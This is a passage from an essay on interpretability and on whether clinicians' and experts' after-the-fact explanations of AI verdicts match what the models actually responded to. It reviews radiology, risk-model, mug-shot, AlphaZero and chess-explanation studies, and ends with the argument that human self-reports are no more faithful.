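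In the third department, radiologists judged the maturity of children's bones from X-rays of the hand. The tool entered its estimate in the report before the radiologist opened the case. One radiologist thought they might disagree with the tool if it was looking at the wrist bones. A colleague agreed, then asked, "Yeah, but is it looking at the wrist bones?" Neither of them knew. Radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments either regularly ignored the tools' results or accepted them without much reflection.

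The difference between chest and breast probably has a lot to do with the images. On a CT scan, a radiologist can follow a white dot from slice to slice. If it continues as a tube, it is a blood vessel, and if it stops abruptly, it is probably a nodule, so a second look often shows which it is. Breast tissue is harder to read, and colleagues often disagreed about what the same spot meant.

Ana's radiologist behaves more like this hospital's chest radiologists than like its mammogram readers, most of whom did not invent a reason for a mark they could not explain. A tool known to be more accurate than the radiologists would be harder to ignore, so the temptation to find a reason should grow as the tools improve, though this is a guess that the fieldwork can't confirm.

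There is very little direct evidence about the last step, in which a clinician writes the reason down. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists reached their judgments, but they mostly describe what people did and said at the screen rather than how they worded their reports. Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, reviewed 44 studies based on interviews, focus groups and observation. Only five involved watching people at work, and participants in many of the others discussed AI tools that did not exist yet.

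One of the five studies, by Jussupow and colleagues, followed 14 radiologists at a German hospital who used software to diagnose strokes. According to Kuo and colleagues' summary, some radiologists evaluated the software's result whether or not it agreed with them, some valued it when it confirmed what they already thought, and some found no benefit in it. These findings cover how the radiologists treated a result, but not what they wrote in the patient's file. Clinicians very likely do supply reasons for findings they didn't make, as many people in the debate about AI explanations in medicine assume, but nobody seems to have counted how often.

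### What a heatmap leaves out

Many tools offer a heatmap as an explanation. A common method for producing one is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). It works on image networks that divide the picture into a coarse grid and compute, for every cell of the grid, the strength of many learned features. The heat in a cell is

max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here A₁ is the strength of the first feature in that cell, and w₁ measures how much the network's score for the diagnosis would rise if that feature became slightly stronger across the image. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it in.

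The formula shows why a heatmap gives only a location. In DenseNet-121, a network often used for medical images, the number of features n is 1,024. The sum adds all these features together, so two cells can be equally red for different reasons, and nobody can recover those reasons from the map. The max function also removes every cell whose total counts against the diagnosis. The grid is usually only 7 cells by 7, so on a chest X-ray each cell covers a square roughly five centimetres across, which may contain lung, rib, blood vessel and part of the heart.

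A doctor who sees a red patch on a heatmap of the lower right lung will naturally pick out whatever she would have cared about there herself, perhaps a faint haziness that suggests pneumonia. The heatmap then seems to confirm that the network responded to the haziness too.

Heatmaps can expose a bad reason when they highlight part of an image that has nothing to do with the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with almost perfect accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained such networks and found that they did much worse on images from other hospitals. The training X-rays of patients with COVID-19 had come from different sources than those of other patients, and the networks had partly learned to recognize the source. The heatmaps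 often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that technicians add to mark left and right.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. It was fairly easy to spot here because the letters are outside the lungs. If the two sources had differed in the brightness of the lungs, the heatmap would have been red over the lungs, and any doctor could have given a plausible reason for it.

Later work suggests that these less visible shortcuts are common. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can tell a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do, even when the image is badly degraded. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer.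 The predictions were modestly better than chance. Knees presumably don't show whether a person eats beans, so the networks must have used traces of something else, such as the clinic or the X-ray machine.

Nobody would try to explain the bean network's predictions by pointing to the kneecap. But if the same network had predicted arthritis from the same traces, an orthopaedic surgeon could have found a narrowed joint in most of the positive cases and used it to explain the predictions. The surgeon would need an experiment on the network to find out whether it had used the narrowing.

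### Experiments with plausible explanations

Several experiments have tested whether explanations help clinicians reach the right answer. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) reports one of the more encouraging results. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either an AI score alone or the same score with a heatmap. Those with heatmaps did 4.7 percentage points better. The heatmap added no prediction, so the benefit must have come from how the radiologists used it. The researchers think the heatmap let radiologists verify the score by checking the highlighted area for a lesion.

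Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how a bad model affects clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US and showed them cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with a heatmap.

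The researchers had also built deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which could have revealed the bias. But accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw the heatmaps, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, so they may have noticed the irrelevant highlighting without realizing that it was a sign of bias.

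Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested written explanations. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave them its prediction, which was right in 10 of each person's 12 cases. Some people saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model from 2023.

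Like Ana's radiologist, the language model was explaining a diagnosis it had not made. It wrote its reasons afterwards to fit the classifier's prediction, and it still found reasons when the classifier was wrong. In those cases it cited standard warning signs that were only partly present or hard to make out, such as an irregular border or two halves that don't match. It rarely made up features.

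These explanations persuaded people whether or not the prediction was right. They raised accuracy by 13.4 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for the prediction alone. When the prediction was wrong, they also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a university summary of the study, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

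In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Compared with predictions alone, the language model's explanations did not significantly change the doctors' accuracy, but they did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training protects doctors from bad explanations.

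Training probably helps, but this experiment can't show well how much. The task was so hard that the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so there were very few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts people as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, but a doctor who knew little about skin could meet this condition without deferring. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, is better evidence. Even the doctors were more easily swayed when they saw the prediction before forming their own view. With the language model's explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 points higher when the prediction came first.

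In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered written questions, then saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether the citations supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the paper also reports false reliance on the model.

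In 48 cases, a physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the supportive citations weren't randomly assigned, so the questions where a textbook seems to support the wrong answer may just be harder. It was still reasonable for physicians to be swayed by a supporting citation, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found one and on 66% of the others.

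These results are compatible, because an explanation that makes people follow the AI more will help on average if the AI is usually right. In the melanoma experiment, the AI was right in 10 of 12 cases, so the gain of 13.4 points when it was right outweighed the loss of 21.1 points when it was wrong. People given the language model's explanations improved the most overall, by 7.7 points. But compared with the prediction alone, the explanations added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people had reacted the same way to a worse classifier, the explanations would have done more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time. Even professionals did much worse with Jabbour's biased models.

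It also matters whether the person can check the explanation. A radiologist can look where the heatmap is red and see whether there is a lesion. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can only look at the mole, and the border will seem irregular once the explanation has mentioned it. Most of the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could probably have recognized that a highlighted patch was irrelevant if they had asked whether the model was wrong, but a heatmap more naturally prompts people to ask which features the model used.

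So none of these experiments shows that explanations in general help or hurt. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a wider review, also found both positive and negative effects. The experiments measure whether people reach the right answer, which they can do even with an unfaithful explanation, as they would with Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights.

### What clinicians want from an explanation

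Clinicians often care less about faithfulness than the researchers do. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care in 2024 and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Two explanation methods gave different lists of the factors behind the same alert. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other.

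The two lists could not both be a good account of the same alert, but this did not worry the participants much as long as the alert was correct. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was going on with the patient. A senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Several wanted explanations that matched how they already thought about patients. They expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with the tool, and said that repeated use and accurate predictions would do more than explanations to build their trust.

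This is a sensible attitude at the bedside. The alert prompts the nurse to examine the patient, and she bases her notes on that examination. This is close to relying on a track-record reason. But the prediction was correct in both scenarios, and none of the participants had used an AI tool of this kind at work. They were saying how they would react to conflicting explanations of true alerts, whereas at work nobody would tell them which alerts were true.

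Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked ten experienced UK radiologists to judge how far lung cancers had spread. Each read three cases and could revise the assessment twice, once after seeing an AI recommendation and again after an explanation for it. Each explanation was a heatmap, a plot of concepts the model had supposedly learned, or a decision tree. Only one assessment changed after an explanation. The radiologists still said they would be more willing to adopt a system with any of these explanations than one with none, and six of the ten liked the heatmap best, mainly because it was easy to use.

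No AI system produced these recommendations or explanations. The researchers based them on a consultant radiologist's real reports, to avoid the inaccuracies of actual explanation software. The radiologists were therefore praising explanations that were presented as an AI's but based on a colleague's reports. They valued the explanations' agreement with clinical reasoning, which the researchers had built in. The ten participants are also among the paper's authors, which may have made their assessments more favorable.

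Some explanations in the study exposed a crude rule in the simulated system, such as classifying tumours by their distance from the main one. Participants often blamed the explanation instead of the system, and rated it poorly for being clinically irrelevant. If developers of real systems followed such ratings, they would tend to remove the explanations that reveal a model's mistakes and keep those that sound like a radiologist's.

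### Findings that a second look cannot confirm

Software already in use makes findings that experts struggle to see, or can't see at all, in the same images. PANDA, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba with several hospitals, looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye. Doctors order these scans for many reasons but don't normally use them to look for this cancer, because without the dye an early tumour looks almost the same as the tissue around it. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao et al., 2023) reports that PANDA detected considerably more of the cancers than the average radiologist did on the same scans, with fewer false alarms.

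A hospital in the city of Ningbo has run the system on its routine scans since late 2024. The New York Times reported in January 2026 on one of the hospital's patients, a retired bricklayer who had come in for a diabetes check-up. A few days later, a pancreatic surgeon he had never met rang and asked him to come back for more tests. The patient had an early tumour, which the surgeon removed.

The system's track record gave the surgeon enough reason to order a better scan, so he did not need to explain what the software had responded to. If a contrast scan then shows a tumour that any specialist can see, the patient has an ordinary medical reason for the operation. If it shows nothing, the mark on the first scan does not oblige anyone to operate.

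Doctors can't confirm a breast cancer risk score with a better scan, because there may be no tumour yet. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized Clairity Breast, software that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from an ordinary screening mammogram, even one that looks normal to the radiologist. Her doctor receives the score and can discuss extra screening with her. If she never develops cancer, that won't show that the score was wrong.

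When a patient asks why an AI rated her breast cancer risk as high, her doctor can truthfully say that women with scores like hers develop the disease more often. The doctor may also be tempted to mention her dense breast tissue, which does increase the risk and is visible on the screen. But neither of them can tell whether it contributed much to her score.

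## How to test whether a reconstructed reason is true of the machine

When a patient asks about her risk score and her doctor mentions dense breast tissue, the doctor is making a claim about how the software produced the score. Someone with access to the software can test that claim in three main ways. In an intervention test, researchers remove the named feature from the input and see whether the output changes. In a prediction test, they use the reason to predict the system's outputs on new cases and check whether the predictions are right. In a transfer test, they teach people the reason and see whether those people then make better decisions.

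To test "slight asymmetry" by intervention, an engineer would edit the asymmetry out of Ana's mammogram and run the system again. To test it by prediction, radiologists would mark the asymmetries in a thousand new mammograms without knowing the system's verdicts, and the engineer would compare their marks with the system's flags. For a transfer test, researchers would train half of a group of radiologists to take slight asymmetries more seriously, then check whether that half caught more cancers than the other half without raising more false alarms.

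Only the intervention directly tests the reason the system acts on, because it changes the feature and nothing else in the scan. Even if the radiologists' marks predict the flags, the system might be responding to a texture that is more common in asymmetrical breasts. Passing the prediction test shows only that the reason reliably predicts what the system will do in similar cases. Commentators could predict KataGo's play in this way using the concept of a living group, until a player built a ring-shaped group of stones. Failing the test is stronger evidence, because a reason that predicts none of the verdicts can hardly be what usually drives them.

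A reason that passes the transfer test is useful to people, most likely because it is a good justifying reason. If radiologists find more cancers after learning to look for asymmetry, then asymmetry is probably evidence of cancer, even if the system responded to something else. We learn very little about the machine when a reason fails the test, because the operative reason might be a few hundred tiny differences in brightness that nobody could learn to see.

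### Erasing the asymmetry

Suppose a hospital collects 100 scans that the system flagged, and radiologists attributed each flag to a slight asymmetry. An engineer erases the asymmetry in each scan by replacing the denser tissue with tissue copied from the same place in the other breast. She runs the system again, and it clears 12 of the 100. She then takes the original scans, replaces a random patch of equal size in each the same way, and reruns the system. This time it clears 10.

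The random patches are a control for how many flags disappear because of the editing alone. Some of the 100 scans were barely suspicious enough for a flag, so almost any change would have cleared them. The random patches cleared 10 scans and removing the asymmetry cleared 12, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 scans. If the random patches had cleared only 1, the same 12 would be fairly good evidence that the asymmetry sometimes mattered. Even then, 88 women would have a report naming a feature whose removal did not change the verdict.

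Counting flags also misses changes in score that don't cross the threshold. If the system flags every scan that scores above 0.5, erasing the asymmetry might lower a score from 0.95 to 0.6 without removing the flag. The engineer should therefore compare the scores as well. She could also run the experiment in reverse, adding an asymmetry to scans that the system had not flagged.

Redundant features can still mislead her. Perhaps the system flags a scan if it contains either the asymmetry or a certain texture. If a scan has both, erasing only one doesn't remove the flag, so each looks irrelevant when she tests it alone. Suppose erasing the asymmetry clears 12 scans and erasing the texture clears 11, but erasing both clears 70, while the same amount of random editing clears 15. The asymmetry would then have contributed to many of the flags. But she would discover this only if she thought to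 test the texture, which radiologists have no word for.

The edited images are also unnatural. Copied tissue leaves a faint seam, and no real breast contains an exact mirror image of part of the other. A network trained on real mammograms may react to such images unpredictably. It might respond to the seam as it would to the edge of a tumour, and still flag the image, but for a new reason. She therefore has to edit the random patches in the same way, so that they have seams too. They are a poor control if most of them fall on fatty tissue, where a seam may affect the network less, so she should choose patches that match the asymmetry in density.

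### Race in X-rays

The networks that Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained to recognize patients' self-reported race from medical images showed this kind of redundancy. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99.

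To find out how the networks did it, the researchers tested possible explanations, such as average differences between groups in body size, breast density, bone density or disease. For most of these, they checked whether a model could make the same predictions from the proposed feature without the image. A model given only body-mass index scored 0.55. Breast density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the network given the mammograms. Diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65, far below the 0.95 or more that networks achieved with chest X-rays.

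The researchers tested whether the networks relied on bone density by altering the images. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so they cut off the brightest part of the range, and the networks still scored 0.96 and 0.94 on two large datasets. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible. However, a network trained on data in which every group had the same distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Disease may therefore have contributed to the higher scores, although changing the training data could have lowered the score for other reasons.

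To see whether the information was in a particular place, the researchers also divided chest X-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, but in most cases a single square alone was almost as good as the whole image. An engineer who erased the squares one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though most contained enough information for the task. Blacking out the areas that heatmaps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

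All of the failed explanations were plausible. Earlier studies had found average differences in bone density between Black and white patients, and an expert could have cited them to support bone density as the reason. The experiments are strong evidence against each of these features as the main explanation, but they don't rule out a mixture. Gichoya and colleagues say that these and other features together could account for part of the performance.

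Later work has not settled the matter. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and did worse at other institutions. The researchers concluded that the models were inferring race from known confounders they had predicted, such as traits that are more common in some groups than others. That may be true of heart ultrasound, but it might not explain the X-ray results, which held up across hospitals. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the puzzle extends beyond images.

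### Rebuilding a risk model from asymmetry

For at least one real system, "asymmetry" is a fairly good explanation. Mirai is a network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from her mammogram. In February 2024, *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* called it largely a black box and said it was unclear why it seemed to perform well. A month later, *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Mirai's predictions depend on differences between the left and right breasts.

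They did so by building a simpler model. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society that publishes the journal, they kept the part of Mirai that turns an image into learned features and replaced the rest with a module that compares tissue in the two breasts. If the new model did nearly as well, left-right differences would be enough to account for most of Mirai's success.

AsymMirai predicted cancer nearly as well as Mirai. Its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with Mirai's 0.84, and 0.66 within five years, compared with 0.71. Since guessing scores 0.5, AsymMirai kept about 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing at one year and 76% at five. It did best in 183 patients for whom it highlighted the same tissue on repeated mammograms, with a three-year AUC of 0.92. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that local differences between the breasts were "a key to Mirai's reasoning".

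The AUC figures are weaker support for this than they seem, because two equally accurate models can still disagree about individual women. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 5-year breast cancer risk from mammogram data*, a trade press report, gives a correlation of about 0.7 between the two models' scores on 210,067 mammograms, so roughly half of the variation in one model's scores goes with variation in the other's. Any two decent models of the same disease would agree to some extent, and these two also share a front end. A woman who wants to know why Mirai gave her a high score could easily be one the models disagree about.

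AsymMirai compares features that Mirai's front end learned, and these need not match anything that a radiologist would call an asymmetry. *AsymMirai new mammography based deep learning model for breast cancer risk prediction*, another trade report, notes that the model doesn't rely exclusively on left-right differences. So the reconstruction partly succeeded, but the evidence comes from a prediction test. Running Mirai itself on mammograms with the differences edited out would test the reconstruction more directly.

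Mirai's accuracy varies between settings. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk in Mexican women* (2024) reports an overall score of 0.63 on a measure similar to the AUC. The score was 0.63 for one make of mammography machine and 0.55 for another, though the margins of error overlap a lot. If the difference is real, Mirai may respond partly to traces the machine leaves in the image, or its front end may work less well on unfamiliar images.

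### Naming what an algorithm found in faces

In these medical cases, researchers thought of the candidate reasons themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, instead designed a procedure for other people to find and name a machine's reasons. They trained an algorithm to predict whether American judges would jail a defendant before trial. By law the decision should depend on the defendant's risk, but the mug shot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the algorithm could predict. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of its ranking by face, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

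The obvious explanations did not fully account for the algorithm's predictions. Age, gender, race, skin colour and four traits from earlier psychological research, such as how trustworthy a face looks, together explained 22.3% of the variation in them. Ordinary people who guessed which defendants a judge would jail did only a little better than chance, and the algorithm stayed highly predictive after the researchers controlled for these guesses.

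To find out what else the algorithm had picked up, the researchers used software to alter a mug shot gradually so that the predicted chance of detention rose or fell as much as possible. This produced pairs of artificial faces that differed only in ways that affected the prediction. People recruited online guessed which face in each pair had the higher prediction, learned whether they were right and earned money for accuracy. Their accuracy started only modestly above 50% and soon reached nearly 70%. They then described the difference in their own words. According to Bocconi University's report on the research, over 30% of them named some version of "well-groomed".

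Ludwig and Mullainathan asked independent participants to name the feature that differed between the faces, because they worried that researchers might project their own ideas onto the faces, as people do with ink blots. The same worry applies to anyone who explains a machine's verdict after studying the case, including the commentators on Move 37. A separate group then rated real mug shots for the named feature, grooming, and the ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions. When Ludwig and Mullainathan produced new pairs of faces that did not differ in grooming, participants consistently named a second feature, "heavy-faced", and ratings of that feature also correlated with the predictions.

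Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 points for heaviness. In a laboratory experiment, people playing the judge read criminal records and saw mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less groomed, or heavier or lighter. They were more likely to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants.

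That experiment intervened on people, so it supports grooming as a reason that can sway human judgment but doesn't show what the algorithm responded to. The artificial pairs are more direct evidence, because the differences within each pair did change the algorithm's output. But the software changed many pixels at once, and "well-groomed" summarizes what people noticed. The ratings of real mug shots test how well that summary predicts the algorithm's output. Together, these results are much better evidence than an expert's impression, though a direct test would alter only the grooming and run the algorithm again.

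The two new features were more informative than race or skin colour, but grooming explained only a fraction of the algorithm's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan take this as a sign that many other factors remain to be found. A defendant told that the algorithm predicted detention because he looked unkempt would be getting a small part of the explanation, and possibly not the part that mattered in his case.

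### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

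They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers v. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line from its search, and solved

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of the worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. The solution is therefore a concept that is at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one after every move. Minimizing the sum keeps most of the numbers in v at zero.

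The researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each candidate concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped the weaker version in positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human ones well enough.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved. Three of them had 12 puzzles in each round and went from 0 to 5, 4 to 7, and 3 to 5 correct. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3, and worse on 2.

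In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to push a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakened the position of Black's king, so the detour was not the waste of time it appears to be. In one continuation, the weakness made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

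*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before any teaching but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept, because Black seemed to have a good reply with a rook. AlphaZero's analysis continued with that reply and treated the rook as misplaced. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. The researchers think the players may have fallen back on familiar strategies.

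The study had only four players and no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The later puzzles may also have been easier. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped separate these explanations.

The grandmasters saw positions and solutions, with no labels or verbal explanations of the concepts. The researchers wrote the descriptions in the paper themselves, and they say these may not capture the concepts fully. So even if the players learned exactly what the method extracted from AlphaZero, this wouldn't confirm any verbal account of it. They may have acquired a skill they could not fully explain, like the Go professionals who became comfortable with moves such as move 37 by practising with programs.

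Finding a concept inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. In the 2023 version, the researchers tested for this by adding a little of a concept's vector to AlphaZero's internal activity and checking whether it then solved more puzzles on that theme. It did, especially when the vector represented the concept well. But they ran this test on strategic themes that humans had already labelled, so the result supports the method more than it supports the particular concepts that the grandmasters studied.

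### Scoring explanations of chess moves

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, October 2026) develops a stricter prediction test for reasons given in words. Press and Golubev had language models explain why Stockfish, the strongest chess program, prefers one move to another. A machine reconstructs these reasons in place of a human, but the same test could apply to a grandmaster's.

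Each explanation must be a motif, a small piece of code that is either true or false of a position. Stockfish plays on from its preferred move and from a weaker one, producing two sets of positions. The researchers show the language model four positions from each set, and it proposes motifs that are true after the preferred move and false after the weaker one. They then test every motif on 24 positions the model has not seen. Eight follow the preferred move, eight follow the weaker one, and eight are nearby negatives, in which the player makes the preferred move but spoils the advantage a little later.

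Nearby negatives catch explanations that fit by accident. In one example, the motif was a black pawn on a certain square. The pawn was there after the good move but not after the weaker one, so the motif separated the two sets perfectly. But the pawn was also there in the nearby negatives, where the advantage had gone, so it could not be what made the position good. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups, so a motif that is wrong about every nearby negative scores zero.

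Anthropic's language model Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when the researchers only asked it for motifs. One of its motifs required only that the two queens stand on particular squares. The researchers then had it propose general motifs over 100 rounds, tested each on 200,000 positions, and kept those that occurred more often in winning positions than in losing ones. When they used these motifs to explain the same moves, Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models they tested.

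Even 29.6% is a low score. By simple arithmetic, a motif that was true or false at random in every position would average about 35%, because it would seldom be wrong about a whole group. Real motifs are often wrong about a whole group because the positions in it look alike. The better motifs do seem to contain some chess knowledge, since sets of motifs with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better.

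Press and Golubev say that the score measures how well the ideas separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". They do not examine Stockfish's internals. A motif with a perfect score would be a very good reason to like a position and would predict Stockfish's verdict well, but Stockfish might still have reached that verdict in a different way.

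### How much expert approval proves

Press and Golubev also asked fifteen titled chess players to compare explanations. In each question, a player saw two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one produced by simple prompting and the other by the longer procedure, and chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better. Two players judging the same pair agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across 232 responses, players preferred the explanation with the higher score 60.8% of the time, with a margin of error that just includes 50%. On the questions where everybody agreed, this rose to 77.5%, with a wider margin.

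So strong players' approval is at best a rough guide to whether a chess explanation holds up in similar positions, even though that is a question about chess. It should be a worse guide to faithfulness, since players aren't trained in how Stockfish works internally.

Expert approval of a reconstructed reason is stronger evidence that the reason is faithful (true of the machine) when experts rarely approve of unfaithful ones. Suppose that half of all reconstructed reasons are faithful, and that experts approve of 90% of the faithful ones and 80% of the unfaithful ones. Their approval would then raise the probability that a reason is faithful from 50% to only 53%. If they approved of just 20% of the unfaithful ones, it would rise to 82%. These numbers are invented, but the higher rate of false approval seems more realistic for a superhuman judgment, because people who look for support for a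 correct verdict nearly always find some.

Wang's check of swapping the outcome would help measure the rate of false approval, which collecting more approvals does not reveal. Researchers could count how often experts find a convincing reason for a flag the machine never raised. If experts do so nearly as often as for real flags, their approval is almost worthless as evidence about the machine.

Experts' disapproval of a proposed reason is also weak evidence that the machine didn't use it. Most radiologists would have rejected the suggestion that a chest X-ray reveals a patient's race, but neural networks can identify race from the image. Radiologists would also have rejected the letters in the corner of an image as a reason to diagnose COVID-19, but some networks used them.

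Experts can still suggest reasons to test, as the online participants did for the mug shots. If ten radiologists name the asymmetry in Ana's scan, an engineer can test that reason first by erasing the asymmetry.

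## Whether people's explanations of their own decisions are any better

An engineer can test whether the asymmetry in Ana's scan contributed to the flag. Nobody runs such a test on a radiologist who recommends a biopsy without any software and gives the same reason. Her colleagues and patient accept her explanation, although she may be wrong about why she recommended the biopsy. Some philosophers think that people's explanations of a machine's verdict should also be accepted without such a test.

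### The parity argument

Applied to reconstructed reasons, the argument has four steps:

1. People often misreport why they decided as they did.
2. We accept their reasons anyway, and it is reasonable to do so.
3. No difference between people and machines justifies a stricter standard for machines.
4. So we should also accept reconstructed reasons for a machine's verdict, even if they misreport what produced it.

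*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version of the worry that critics hold automated decisions to an "unrealistically high standard" because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge who explains a sentence lists the factors she considered and says which weighed most. She doesn't, and couldn't, describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that we should expect the same kind of explanation from software, and that an account of its inner workings would usually be no use to the people affected.

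Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, apply the argument to medicine. They write that experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgments, "yet we confidently rely on them regardless". They see no reason to be stricter with explanation software. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that other critics call the demand for explainable medical AI ad hoc because doctors' decisions are often opaque too.

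Both papers defend explanations that software produces by probing a model. In an example from Zerilli and colleagues, a car insurer tells a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest tier if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the figure and running the model again. Using the argument to defend "slight asymmetry" stretches it, because the radiologist arrived at that reason without consulting the system.

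### Choosing between identical stockings

Much of the evidence for the first premise goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, 52 passersby in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and explained why. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the shares that chose each pair, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everybody denied that it had influenced them.

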